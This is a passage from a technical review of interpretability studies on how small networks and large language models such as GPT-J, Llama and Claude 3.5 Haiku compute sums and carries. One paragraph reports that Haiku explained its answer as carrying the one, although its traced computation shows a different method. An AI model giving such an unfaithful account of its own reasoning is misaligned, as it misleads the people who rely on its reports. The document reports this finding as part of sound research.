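The number of frequencies grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. With the original settings, nine would suffice for a modulus of 59,000. McCracken and colleagues also found roughly logarithmic growth in trained networks, across moduli of very different sizes. But the simplest networks, with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding, learn every possible frequency. Adding a layer or a trainable embedding reduces the number to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

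McCracken and colleagues claim that their plan covers the clock and pizza algorithms, Andrey Gromov's hand-built solution for networks that square their activations, and the earlier finding that using every frequency maximises the margin. They say it also covers an account by Bilal Chughtai and colleagues that treats numbers as rotations. As evidence, they show that in MLPs with one to four layers, across many training settings, they could replace the neurons' inputs with fitted sine waves without reducing accuracy.

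However, the unification is partly a matter of definition. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that any neuron whose response follows a sine wave is active on an approximate coset. The main empirical finding is that neurons learn such waves, and even this depends on the network. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) shows that a single neuron trained on the task does not necessarily learn a single frequency.

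### Looking up the numbers first

In all these experiments, the network receives the two numbers directly. In *Assign and Add* (Exoo, Bietti and Sous, 2026), a small transformer has to find them first. A typical input assigns values to a few variables, such as $c = 1$, $b = 17$ and $a = 42$, then asks for $b + 19$ modulo 59. The network has two attention layers with one head each, followed by a single MLP.

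In the first layer, each assigned number attends to the variable in front of it, which labels the number. The final equals sign attends to the two items in the sum. In the second layer, the equals sign attends to the numbers whose labels match those items, in this case 17. The MLP then receives almost the same vector as it would for 17 + 19, and adds the numbers with Fourier features.

Exoo and colleagues isolated the addition step by feeding the two number vectors directly to the MLP, without the lookup. The MLP answered 99.94% of the 3,481 pairs correctly, making about two mistakes. The full network scored 99.4% on sums it had never seen in any form, and 99.6% on sums with a variable on a side where that variable had never appeared in training.

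This closely matches Golkar and colleagues' proposal, because attention selects the relevant numbers and the MLP then does a continuous computation. The two parts can also fail separately. Late in training, the network still failed on every sum of two variables with $b$ on the right, a position missing from the training data. The adding part already worked, but the equals sign attended too weakly to $b$ to retrieve its value. Accuracy on these sums rose as this attention improved.

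### Why approximate steps can give exact answers

Yip and colleagues trained their networks until they were right on all 3,481 pairs. The neurons are not perfect cosines, their phases are uneven, and their sum differs from the integral by several per cent. The answers can still be right because they depend only on which logit is highest. Since the number of pairs is finite, there is a smallest margin between the correct logit and the next highest, and every answer is right if the errors never close that margin.

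The network from *Assign and Add* uses the same kind of Fourier features with the same modulus, but its adding part, when isolated, ranks a wrong answer first on about two of the 3,481 pairs. That difference from a perfect score seems too small to justify calling one network an exact algorithm and the other an approximation.

In learned modular addition, the answers and the formula can be exact even though the trained computation is approximate. The answers are exact if the network gets every entry in the table right, which researchers can prove for a particular network by running it on every pair. The clock formula is exact because the correct answer always gets the highest value. The trained computation only approximates that formula, and none of these studies found a step that restores clean discrete values before the logits. In this report's terms, it is an approximate continuous mechanism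 whose error stays below the margin on every possible input.

An exact discrete algorithm also has to work for inputs of any size, but this requirement can't be applied when the table already covers every input the network can take. A network trained modulo 59 has no token for the number 60, so nobody can test it on larger numbers without changing the network. A stored list of all 3,481 answers would get the same perfect score. The results on unseen pairs rule out simple memorisation, but researchers had to analyse the weights and activations to find out which general method the networks had learned.

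## How do large language models add two numbers?

The last digit of a sum wraps around like a clock, although the sum itself doesn't. The last digit of 36 + 59 depends only on the 6 and the 9, so finding it is addition modulo 10. Several groups have found that language models combine such modular arithmetic with a rough estimate of the sum's size, but the groups disagree about how best to describe the combination.

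Most of this research uses sums whose answer fits in a single token. Llama 3 has one token for every whole number up to 999, and GPT-J, an older open model, has one for every number up to 361. The model must therefore produce the whole answer in one pass through its layers, and it cannot round intermediate results by writing them down as digits.

### A rough size and a set of remainders

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave an early account in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a model with 48 layers, on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", using numbers up to 260. The fine-tuned model answered 99.74% of new questions correctly. They then applied the model's output weights to the residual stream after each layer, a technique called the *logit lens*, to see which answer the model would give if it stopped there. Between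 layers 20 and 30, the answer was usually wrong but often within 10 of the right one.

Zhou and colleagues also applied the output weights to the output of each attention and MLP layer separately. For 15 + 93, most MLPs raised the logits of numbers close to 108, but the MLP in layer 33 raised the logits of all even numbers. They described such patterns as sums of waves over the possible answers. Waves with long periods favour numbers of roughly the right size, while those with short periods, mainly 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, favour numbers that leave the right remainder when divided by the period.

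Identifying the sum takes both long-period and short-period waves. Suppose each wave has a height of 1 and peaks at 108. At 109, a wave with period 520 has fallen by only 0.00007, so a tiny error would move its peak to the wrong number. A wave with period 2 has fallen by 2, but it is just as high at 106 and 110 as at 108. When the waves are added together, the long one narrows the sum to a range and the short ones determine the exact number within it.

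To test this, Zhou and colleagues removed either the long or the short waves from the outputs of each type of layer, with the boundary at a period of about 10. The table shows the model's accuracy afterwards.

| Layers changed | Long waves removed | Short waves removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLPs | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

Without the long waves in the MLPs, the model's answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 but usually had the right last digit. Without the short waves in attention, the errors were smaller than 6. Zhou and colleagues concluded that the MLPs mainly estimate the size of the answer and attention mainly finds the remainders. The table strongly supports the claim about the MLPs, but the claim about attention is less clear. The model still got 78% of its answers right without the short waves in attention, and only 27% when they were removed from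 the MLPs as well, so the MLPs must supply much of the same information.

The periodic features came from the model's earlier training on text. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on addition from scratch, it had no such features. It reached 94.4% accuracy and was often off by one, as expected of a model that only estimates the size of the answer. The much smaller GPT-2-small reached 54% accuracy when trained from scratch, but 100% in all five runs when it started with number vectors from a model trained on text.

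### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models without fine-tuning them: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. On all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, the models scored 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0%. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the activations for a number $a$ are close to a linear combination of nine quantities, namely $a$ itself and the pairs

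$$\Big(\cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\Big) \qquad \text{for } T = 2,\ 5,\ 10,\ 100$$

With a single period, this is an ordinary helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the version with four periods a generalised helix, in which the representation moves around four circles at different speeds as the number increases.

To check that GPT-J uses the helix, they took a prompt whose first number wasn't $a$, replaced the activation at that number with the fitted helix for $a$, and measured how much the logit of $a + b$ rose. At the best layer, the real activation for $a$ raised it by 8.34 on average and the helix by 7.21. An approximation using the nine directions in which the activations varied most raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial with nine terms by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, which suggests that the helix doesn't work merely because it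 is flexible enough to fit any data.

Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the sum through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of both numbers to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for $a + b$, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into logits. They identify this process with the clock algorithm from modular addition, which adds the two numbers' angles.

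The explanation is weakest at the middle step, where the MLPs receive helices for $a$ and $b$ and produce one for the sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the multiplication of sines and cosines that the clock algorithm requires, and small networks can get the same result with a different method, the pizza algorithm. The helix for the sum also explained less of the calculation in Llama than in the other two models.

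In this account, the MLPs do most of the computation that Zhou and colleagues attributed to attention. The two accounts may be compatible. In GPT-J, five late attention heads take the helix for the sum from earlier MLPs and pass it to the output. If GPT-2-XL has similar heads, their output would contain many short waves even if an MLP had computed the remainders.

Storing numbers along a line may be too imprecise for exact addition, which may explain why a model would use circles instead. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's number activations with an $R^2$ of 0.997, then added numbers by adding their positions on it. For sums below 100, this gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself. The low score is about what the fit implies. For numbers from 0 to 99, an $R^2$ of 0.997 leaves a typical error of 1.6, so adding two numbers with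 independent errors gives a typical error of 2.2. If the errors are normally distributed, the sum rounds correctly only about 18% of the time.

### Why wrong answers are often off by ten

When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. A missed carry would make an answer 10 too low, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found that these errors were no more common when the last digits summed to 10 or more. They attribute the errors to the step that turns the helix into logits.

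The periods explain why 10 is such a common error. Suppose a model scored each possible answer with the clock formula, giving equal weight to the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The score would then drop by these amounts:

| Distance from the right answer | Drop in score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.88 |
| 2 | 2.51 |
| 5 | 4.05 |
| 10 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0 |

An answer that is off by 10 has the right position on the three faster circles, so only the slow circle lowers its score. The gap between its score and the top score is about one-fifteenth as large as for an answer that is off by 1. Numbers 100 apart share their positions on all four circles and differ only in the straight part of the helix. GPT-J's logits also tend to decrease as the numbers get larger, which explains why its answers are more often too low than too high.

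So an approximate mechanism can produce errors of 10 rather than 1 or 2. Noise moves the answer to whichever number is closest in the model's representation, and on a helix with these periods, 85 is closer to 95 than 94 is. Zhou and colleagues saw the same pattern in other models of the time. All the wrong answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were off by a multiple of 10, as were 93% of those from GPT-J and 87% of those from Google's PaLM-2.

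### Neurons that respond to simple patterns

Nikankin and colleagues studied individual neurons rather than the shape of the number representation. In Llama-3-8B, they found that about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) in the second half of the model were enough for correct arithmetic. They mapped how strongly each neuron responded to every pair of numbers. For 226 − 68, for example, one neuron in layer 24 responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when the first number is even, or when the result leaves a certain remainder after division by a particular number, and each neuron adds a little to the logit of the correct answer, 158.

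An automatic test assigned 91% of the important neurons to at least one such pattern. The test was fairly lenient, since it required only a 60% overlap between the prompts that most activated a neuron and those that fitted the pattern. Ablation gives better evidence, because removing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on matching questions from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and lowered it less on other questions. Accuracy did not fall to zero, in part because each answer depends on several types of neuron.

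Nikankin and colleagues found that, on average, more neurons matched the question when the model answered wrongly than when it answered correctly, but they raised the correct answer's logit slightly less. The researchers had expected that errors might occur where too few neurons matched. The errors seem to result more from too small a margin between the correct answer's logit and the others than from a missing rule.

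The earliest saved version of Pythia-6.9B that could add well, from training step 23,000 of 143,000, already relied on the heuristics, so they did not replace an earlier method. Removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage that Nikankin and colleagues tested.

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested whether these neurons are used across formats or only for prompts that look like "226 − 68 =". They gave three Llama 3 models the same problems as symbols, Python code and word problems. The overlap across the three formats was greatest in a core of about 50 to 100 neurons per layer. When Llama-3-8B solved a problem in one format and failed in another, copying the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. Copying the activity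 of the same number of random neurons corrected almost none.

That experiment is weaker evidence of a shared calculation than it looks. The copied activity comes from the later layers of a run that has already found the answer, so copying it may simply transfer the answer. Also, although the same neurons take part in each format, a label such as "responds to even results" does not always carry over from symbols to words. Only 53.9% of the shared neurons fell into exactly the same families of patterns in all three formats for addition, and 30.6% on average across the four operations. However, a neuron can belong to several families, and the partial overlap was much higher, at 0.83 between two formats for addition, where 1 is a perfect match.

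### How two paths arrive at 95

Anthropic researchers traced a single sum, 36 + 59, through Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. They trained a feature dictionary to stand in for the model's MLPs and drew a graph of how its features influence one another on the way to the answer. The graph contains two main paths:

- **The rough path** starts with features that respond to the approximate size of each number. They activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates one for a sum near 92.
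- **The last-digit path** starts with features that respond to a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. They activate a feature for that pair of digits, which activates one for a sum ending in 5.

The candidates ending in 5 are 85, 95 and 105, and 95 is the closest to 92. The rough path's estimate is off by 3, but any estimate between 90 and 100 would give the right answer. Because another path supplies the last digit, the estimate has to be accurate only to within 5 instead of 0.5. The graph contains no step that carries the 1, since the estimate of the total already includes it.

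The feature for the pair of digits may seem like a detour, but a single feature cannot respond to a sum directly. Its input is a contribution $f$ from the first number plus a contribution $g$ from the second, and it is active when the total is positive. A feature for "the sum is 5" would have to respond to 1 + 4 and to 2 + 3. But

$$[f(1) + g(4)] + [f(2) + g(3)] = [f(1) + g(3)] + [f(2) + g(4)]$$

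If both brackets on the left are positive, at least one on the right must be too, so the feature would also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The model can avoid this by detecting particular pairs of digits first and combining all the pairs that give the same result in a later layer. The features for pairs therefore work like entries in an addition table.

Interventions support the view that the two paths are separate. When the researchers reversed the activity of the feature for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98. The size was still about right, but the last digit was the one for 9 + 9. When they reversed the feature for the number ending in 9, Haiku answered 91. Again only the last digit changed, but 6 + 6 would have given 92, so the addition table does not explain every result.

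When Haiku was asked how it got 95, its answer described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The graph shows no sign of this method, which is how people explain addition in the texts Haiku learned from.

The entry for 6 and 9 is also active in text with no written sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps Haiku predict the year 1995, because the year is 1959 plus the volume number. Replacing it with the entry for 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998.

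### Adding months as if they were numbers

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B reuses addition to answer questions about months, weekdays and hours. When asked "What month is six months after August?", the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. It does this even though it stores the months on a circle and could answer by moving six places around it.

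Their main tool was a form of patching with a learned subspace. Ordinary patching replaces a whole activation, which contains much more than the month. Feucht and colleagues trained a matrix $\mathbf{R}$ to find a few directions, at most 16, that carry one quantity. They then replaced only the part of the activation along those directions:

$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{x} + \mathbf{R}\mathbf{R}^T(\mathbf{y} - \mathbf{x})$$

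Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation for the original question and $\mathbf{y}$ is the activation for another question. If the original is "two months after April" and the other is "six months after October", replacing the starting month with October should change the answer from June to December.

Just before the MLP in layer 18, such replacements worked more than 95% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. Just after it, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, while replacing the answer now worked almost every time. The MLP in layer 18 therefore seems to combine the two inputs. The circle of months did not appear at the last token, where the model forms its answer, until layers 22 to 25.

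#### Moving sums between tasks

If the result in layer 18 is an ordinary sum, it should also work in other tasks. Feucht and colleagues copied the result of 6 + 8 into questions about months, and Llama answered February. Across the three kinds of question, these transfers gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time. For questions about months, they worked about as often as Llama answers equivalent questions correctly without intervention.

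Sums of 3 and 15 both correspond to March, but copying their activations in the reverse direction, from month questions into ordinary sums, led to different numbers, so the model had not yet reduced the sum modulo 12. When Llama got a month question wrong, the copied activation still produced the correct sum in 63% of cases, such as 30 for "twenty months after October". Llama had often added correctly and then failed to convert the sum into a month.

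Copying the result for six months after August into an ordinary sum raised the probability of 14, but also that of 114, and 114 was sometimes more likely than 14. Feucht and colleagues suggest that Llama does not represent the hundreds in these tasks because the sums are always small. The periods they found in Llama (2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100) fit this explanation. They all divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle.

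#### Twenty-eight neurons

Feucht and colleagues then looked for neurons in the layer 18 MLP that write to the directions they had found for the answer. They identified 28, or 0.2% of the neurons in that MLP. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. Setting all the other neurons in the MLP to zero reduced it only to 86%, mostly because of errors on sums of two large numbers. They may have missed neurons with longer periods.

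The 28 neurons form separate groups, one for each period. Within a group, each neuron contributes an arrow on the circle for that period, and the total of these arrows points to the remainder when the sum is divided by the period. For 18:00 plus four hours, the total on the period-10 circle points to 2, the last digit of 22. Two neurons with period 2 distinguish odd sums from even ones. Without them, probability shifts from the right answer to the numbers just above and below it.

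Each neuron in Llama's MLPs multiplies two values, both computed from the incoming activation. In 17 of the 28 neurons, one value depends on the starting month, day or hour and the other on the amount added. The clock formula requires products of this kind, so the neurons could plausibly perform the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate. But in ordinary sums, both values in every neuron depend on both numbers, so the neurons don't match the formula in a straightforward way.

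The evidence from steering is weaker. Feucht and colleagues trained probes to find the circles in ordinary sums, then used them to steer the model toward a different sum on questions about months, weekdays and hours. This worked, which shows that these questions and ordinary sums share the same directions. But they had to make the circles ten times their normal size. At normal size, the circles may not outweigh other information about the original sum in the activation. The result therefore shows that the circles can control the answer, but not that they normally do so alone. The study also covers only one model and does not explain how Llama turns 14 into February.

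### Why different models learn similar number features

Periods of 2, 5 and 10 appear in many models. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found them in the number vectors of transformers, recurrent networks and older word embeddings, which are fixed vectors learned from the words that appear near each word. It also found them in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text. People use round numbers more often than others, so the counts rise and fall with a period of 10 even before a model is trained on the text.

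A strong period-10 wave therefore does not show that a model can tell last digits apart. Fu and colleagues prove this with a simple construction. Write a number as $n = r + 10m$, where $r$ is the last digit, and represent it by the single value

$$e(n) = A\,r + B\,m$$

The strength of the waves that repeat every 10 numbers depends only on $A$. With $A = 1$ and $B = 0.001$, the numbers ending in 7 all lie just above 7, well away from those ending in 8. If $B$ is raised to 1, the waves are just as strong as before, but 29, 38 and 47 all have the value 11, because the values of numbers with the same last digit are now spread widely enough to overlap with those of numbers with other last digits.

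Trained networks can also have strong period-10 waves in their number vectors without a linear probe being able to read the last digit. Fu and colleagues trained a transformer and an LSTM on the same 10 billion tokens of text, then used a linear probe to read the last digit from each number's vector. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 100, the transformer scored 85 and the LSTM about 0, although the LSTM's period-10 waves were stronger. Adding residual connections like a transformer's to the LSTM largely fixed the problem.

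They then changed the training text to see what the transformer learns the last digits from:

| Training text | Last-digit score |
|---|---|
| Original | 85 |
| At most eight numbers in each sequence | 77 |
| At most one number in each sequence | 45 |
| Numbers swapped between sequences | 29 |
| Each number replaced by a random one, drawn by frequency | about 0 |

The waves were almost the same in all five cases. The model needs data on both the words and the other numbers that each number occurs with.

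Training on sums can also lead a transformer to represent the last digit separately, but only if the sums wrap around. Splitting numbers of up to nine digits into three-digit tokens makes each token of the answer a sum modulo 1,000. Transformers trained on these sums separated remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. When the sums fit in a single token, nothing wrapped around, and probes for these remainders stayed near chance. One of those networks still learned to add pairs it had never seen, so using base-10 remainders is not the only way to add.

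These results weaken any argument based on waves alone, including part of the 2024 evidence from Zhou and colleagues, several of whom also worked on this study. The experiments that removed or replaced features are unaffected, because they tested what the features do.

### Do the helix and the heuristics conflict?

Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded that language models add with an algorithm, while Nikankin and colleagues concluded that they do not. But both groups studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and many of their findings are compatible.

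A neuron that takes its input from a helix can look like a heuristic. If the input follows a wave with period 10 that peaks when the sum ends in 5, and the neuron is active only near the peak, then a map of all pairs of numbers would show it responding to sums ending in 5. Nikankin and colleagues would classify it by the remainder of the result. With a period of 100, a neuron could respond to sums between 40 and 60, which would look like a range heuristic. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted waves of this kind to the inputs of the most important 1% or so of GPT-J's neurons. The fitted inputs preserved about 75% of the performance obtained with the real ones. For the most part, then, the helix describes the neurons' inputs, and the heuristics describe what each neuron responds to.

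The two accounts differ on whether the model forms a sum before it chooses an answer. In a bag of heuristics, many independent neurons each raise the logits of certain answers, and the sum need not exist anywhere until these effects combine. Feucht and colleagues' transfers are evidence against this account for Llama-3.1-8B. Neurons that only raised the logits of number tokens could not turn 6 + 8 into February. The model must represent something like 14 in a form that later layers can convert into a number, a month or an hour. The transfers also strengthen the case for the helix in Llama-3.1-8B, the model where Kantamneni and Tegmark's evidence was weakest.

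But the helix does not explain everything. The fitted waves lost about a quarter of the neurons' performance, and some of the features in Haiku respond to numbers that begin with 9 or 95, which a few waves cannot describe well. The helix also did worse than a generic set of directions when Kantamneni and Tegmark tested it on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation. The account that fits the evidence best is a combined one, in which circles and a rough size represent most of the sum, and many neurons with simple response patterns, including some that do not follow the circles, build the sum and read it out.

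On either description, the computation in these models is approximate. None of the studies found a step that restores an exact whole number before the logits. The remainders come closest to being exact, because the ten possible last digits are far apart on the circles and noise rarely turns one into another. With the last digit settled, the estimate of size can be several units off without changing the answer. Splitting the sum into these two parts makes a noisy calculation much more reliable, but Llama-3.1-8B still got 2% of two-digit sums wrong.

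All of this applies to answers that fit in one token. Gemma-2-9B, for example, has a separate token for each digit and writes the first digit of a sum before the last. To write the 9 in 36 + 59 = 95, it already has to account for the 1 carried from 6 + 9.

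## Why do language models get carries wrong?

A language model that writes the leading digit first has to account for any carry into that digit before writing it, and the carry can start many columns to the right. For example, 4,445 + 5,554 is 9,999, but 4,446 + 5,554 is 10,000, so adding one to the last digit of one number changes every digit of the answer.

When a model adds two numbers, a carry can pass through a column only if the two digits there add up to 9. With random digits, this happens in one column in ten, and three such columns in a row occur once in a thousand. A model that ignores long runs of these columns therefore gets most sums right, so it would receive few corrections during training.

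Writing the units first makes each step easier because, as *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) explains, the model can then work out the next carry using the digit it just wrote. If two digits add up to 9, a 0 in that column of the answer means a carry came in and must pass on, while a 9 means no carry came in and none goes out.

Some small transformers trained only on addition learn circuits that treat carries as discrete values. But general-purpose language models make errors that look more like those of a rough estimate.

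### The carry potential

Wen and colleagues describe carries with two quantities. The *raw sum* $r$ of a column is the sum of its digits before any carry. The *carry potential* $\Phi$ is the amount that all the columns to the right contribute, measured in units of the current column. If $r_j$ is the raw sum $j$ places to the right, then

$$\Phi = \frac{r_1}{10} + \frac{r_2}{100} + \frac{r_3}{1000} + \dots$$

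In 247 + 385 + 167, the raw sums are 6 for the hundreds, 18 for the tens and 19 for the units, so the carry potential at the hundreds is 1.8 + 0.19 = 1.99. Adding the last two digits of each number, 47 + 85 + 67 = 199, and dividing by 100 gives the same result. The carry is the whole-number part, 1, so the hundreds digit is 6 + 1 = 7 and the answer is 799.

Changing 167 to 168 raises the potential to 2.00, the carry to 2 and the answer to 800. A model that stored the potential as a real number would have to distinguish 1.99 from 2.00 to get both sums right.

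### A noisy estimate, rounded down

Wen and colleagues propose that a language model estimates the carry potential with some error and then rounds it down. They call this the *noisy quantisation model*. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and $\delta$ is the fractional part of the true potential, the chance of a wrong carry is

$$P(\text{error}) = Q\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right) + Q\!\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

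where $Q(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$. The first term covers estimates that fall below the correct whole number and make the carry too small. The second covers estimates that reach the next whole number and make it too large. With $\sigma = 0.05$, the formula gives these error rates:

| Carry potential | Distance to the nearest threshold | Predicted error rate |
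|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | 10 standard deviations | close to 0 |
| 1.90 | 2 | 2% |
| 1.98 | 0.4 | 34% |
| 2.00 | 0 | 50% |

A test of this on Qwen3-4B used 10,000 sums of three 10-digit numbers. Each answer ended at the first wrong digit, so earlier mistakes could not cause later ones. Off-by-one errors were common when the potential was near a whole number and rare when it was halfway between two whole numbers. The best fit had a noise level of about 0.05 and an $R^2$ of 0.80.

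The model always wrote its most likely digit, so repeating a sum gave the same answer. The "noise" means errors in the computation that vary from one sum to the next, not random sampling.

Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B showed a similar pattern. In Qwen3-4B, the fitted noise rose from 0.05 for three numbers to 0.12 for four and 0.25 for five. At 0.25, even a potential of 1.5 should produce a wrong carry about 5% of the time.

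However, the formula seems to leave many errors unexplained. With a noise level of 0.05 and random digits, it implies that about 4% of digits should be wrong, but Wen and colleagues measured 13.7% on sums of the same kind. About 93% of the wrong digits were off by one, as the formula predicts. Either the noise varies widely between sums or many of these errors have another cause.

### What the activations contain

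Wen and colleagues trained probes on the last layer's activations just before the model wrote the fifth digit:

| Quantity | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| The digit the model is about to write | 98.81% |
| Last digit of the raw sum | 98.60% |
| Incoming carry | 96.84% |
| Correct digit | 94.85% |
| Carry potential, rounded down | 92.08% |
| Whether the model's digit is correct | 82.41% |

The activations usually contain the raw sum and the carry. Probes could read almost nothing about the current digit before layer 24 of 36, where the raw sum and the carry potential both became readable.

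They used two of these quantities to correct the model's answers. One probe reads the last digit of the raw sum and another estimates the carry potential. Suppose the probes give 6 and 1.95. With a tolerance of 0.1, the carry could be 1 or 2, so the method accepts either 7 or 8 as the answer digit. If the estimated potential is 2.3 instead, only a carry of 2 is plausible, so if the model answered 7, the method changes it to 8.

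This raised the share of correct digits from 86.26% to 89.56%, and the share of completely correct sums from 28.1% to 32.4%. With no tolerance, the method corrected more wrong digits but also made more correct ones wrong. A simpler method, which replaced the model's digit with the output of a probe for the correct digit, got 89.13% of digits right. On Qwen3-8B, the simpler method did better.

The gain shows that the activations contain useful information that the model does not fully use, but it is weak evidence for a real-valued carry potential in particular. A further test shows that the carry is the main problem. With no tolerance, giving the method the true carry raised accuracy to 96.0%, while the true raw sum raised it only to 90.5%.

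The researchers also tried to change the carry directly. They took sums in which the raw sum ended in 3, so that a carry of 1 gives a 4 and a carry of 2 gives a 5. They then pushed the last layer's activation along the line from the average activation for 4 to the average for 5, and recorded how large a push changed the answer:

| Carry potential | Original digit | Push that changed it |
|---|---|---|
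| 1.62 | 4, correct | +0.5 |
| 1.96 | 5, wrong | −0.1 |
| 2.00 | 4, wrong | +0.3 |
| 2.36 | 5, correct | −0.5 |

Sums near the threshold needed smaller pushes, as the noisy quantisation model predicts. But these are only four sums, and the push comes just before the output. At that point, moving an activation from its typical value for a 4 towards its typical value for a 5 should make a 5 more likely, however the language model computed the carry.

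### Does the model look only one column ahead?

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, give a different explanation. They propose that a model estimates the carry from the next column alone and ignores everything further right. If the next column has raw sum $t$, and $c_{\max}$ is the largest carry that could reach that column, the model picks one of these two values at random:

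$$\left\lfloor \frac{t}{10} \right\rfloor \quad\text{or}\quad \left\lfloor \frac{t + c_{\max}}{10} \right\rfloor$$

The brackets mean rounding down. When adding two numbers, $c_{\max}$ is 1. In 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 13, and both expressions give a carry of 1. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, so the carry could be 0 or 1 and the model has to guess.

Baeumel and colleagues tested Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which write one digit at a time, on five sets of 100 sums, each set with a different pattern of carries. As the rule predicts, the models often got the leading digit wrong in the two sets where the tens digits added up to 9, but not in the other three. While the models were writing the hundreds digit, probes could identify the units digit of the answer less than 24% of the time.

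The rule matches the models' overall accuracy less closely than it first appears to. Baeumel and colleagues calculate that the rule should get 97.4% of leading digits right, and Gemma scored between 97.1% and 98.0%. But their calculation treats all 19 possible column sums as equally common. With random digits, 9 is the most common sum, at 10%, so the rule should reach only about 95%. Since Gemma did better than that, it probably uses some information from the units as well.

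Baeumel and colleagues' test results also fit the noisy quantisation model. Two of their difficult examples, 246 + 155 and 256 + 142, have carry potentials of 1.01 and 0.98, both very close to the threshold.

The two explanations are also hard to separate using Wen and colleagues' error curve. Suppose a model adding three long numbers computes the next column's raw sum exactly and uses an average value for everything further right. The columns further right contribute between 0 and 0.3 to the carry potential, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{3/12}/10 = 0.05$, which is the noise level Wen and colleagues found. With random digits, such a model would get 15% of carries wrong at a potential of 0.95 and 37% at 0.98, compared with 16% and 34% from the noise formula.

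Ignoring distant columns may explain some of the noise, but it does not explain why the noise grows so quickly when there are more numbers to add. The same calculation gives 0.058 for four numbers and 0.065 for five, far below the fitted values of 0.12 and 0.25.

Certain sums would separate the two accounts. The table uses short numbers for clarity, and shows how often each account predicts a wrong hundreds digit:

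| Sum | Raw sum of the tens | Carry potential | Noise of 0.05 | One-column lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 233 + 243 + 223 | 9 | 0.99 | 42% | 50% |
| 231 + 240 + 220 | 9 | 0.91 | 4% | 50% |
| 239 + 229 + 129 | 7 | 0.97 | 27% | 0% |
| 231 + 240 + 130 | 10 | 1.01 | 42% | 0% |

In the third sum, the tens add up to 7 and the largest possible incoming carry is 2, so a model that looks one column ahead can rule out a carry. A model with a noisy estimate would often be wrong, because 0.97 is close to 1. Wen and colleagues' 10,000 sums must contain many columns of each type, so grouping the errors by the next column's raw sum would be a simple test.

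Larger models also made errors near thresholds. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several other models on sums of two numbers with up to 100 digits. Carry mistakes were concentrated where the next column's total was 9 or 10. For several models, the mistakes were spread roughly as if each such column had the same independent chance of going wrong. If that chance were 2%, a sum with 15 such columns would be right about 74% of the time.

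These results do not distinguish between the two accounts either, because Bie and colleagues included the incoming carry in each column's total. A total of 10 could come from digits that add up to 10 or from a digit sum of 9 plus a carry, and one-column lookahead handles only the first case correctly. Counting the two cases separately would show whether the models also miss carries that are visible in the next column.

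### A carry potential or a degree of confidence?

A third possibility is that the smooth quantity in the activations is the model's confidence in a discrete carry. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 60% to a carry of 2 and 40% to a carry of 1. Its activations could vary smoothly near the threshold as these probabilities change, even if it never represented a number such as 1.98. This is difficult to rule out in the last layer, where Wen and colleagues did most of their analysis, because the activations there determine the probabilities of neighbouring digits.

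The difference should be clearest far from the thresholds. Potentials of 1.3 and 1.7 both give a carry of 1, and a model could predict it with almost equal confidence in both cases. A probe should be able to tell the two sums apart if the activations hold the potential, but not necessarily if they hold only the carry and the model's confidence. If they do hold the potential, raising the stored value by 0.4 should leave the carry at 1 in the first sum, where the potential becomes 1.7, but change the carry to 2 in the second, where the potential becomes 2.1.

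Wen and colleagues found that the distances between activations change smoothly with the carry potential, which supports the idea that the model stores the potential. But they scored the probe for the potential only after rounding down, so its accuracy does not show whether the probe can distinguish 1.3 from 1.7. They acknowledge that their evidence comes from visualisations and probes and that they have not located the circuit that does the addition. Layer 24, where the carry first becomes readable, would be a better place for this test than the last layer.

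### Learning the leading digit first

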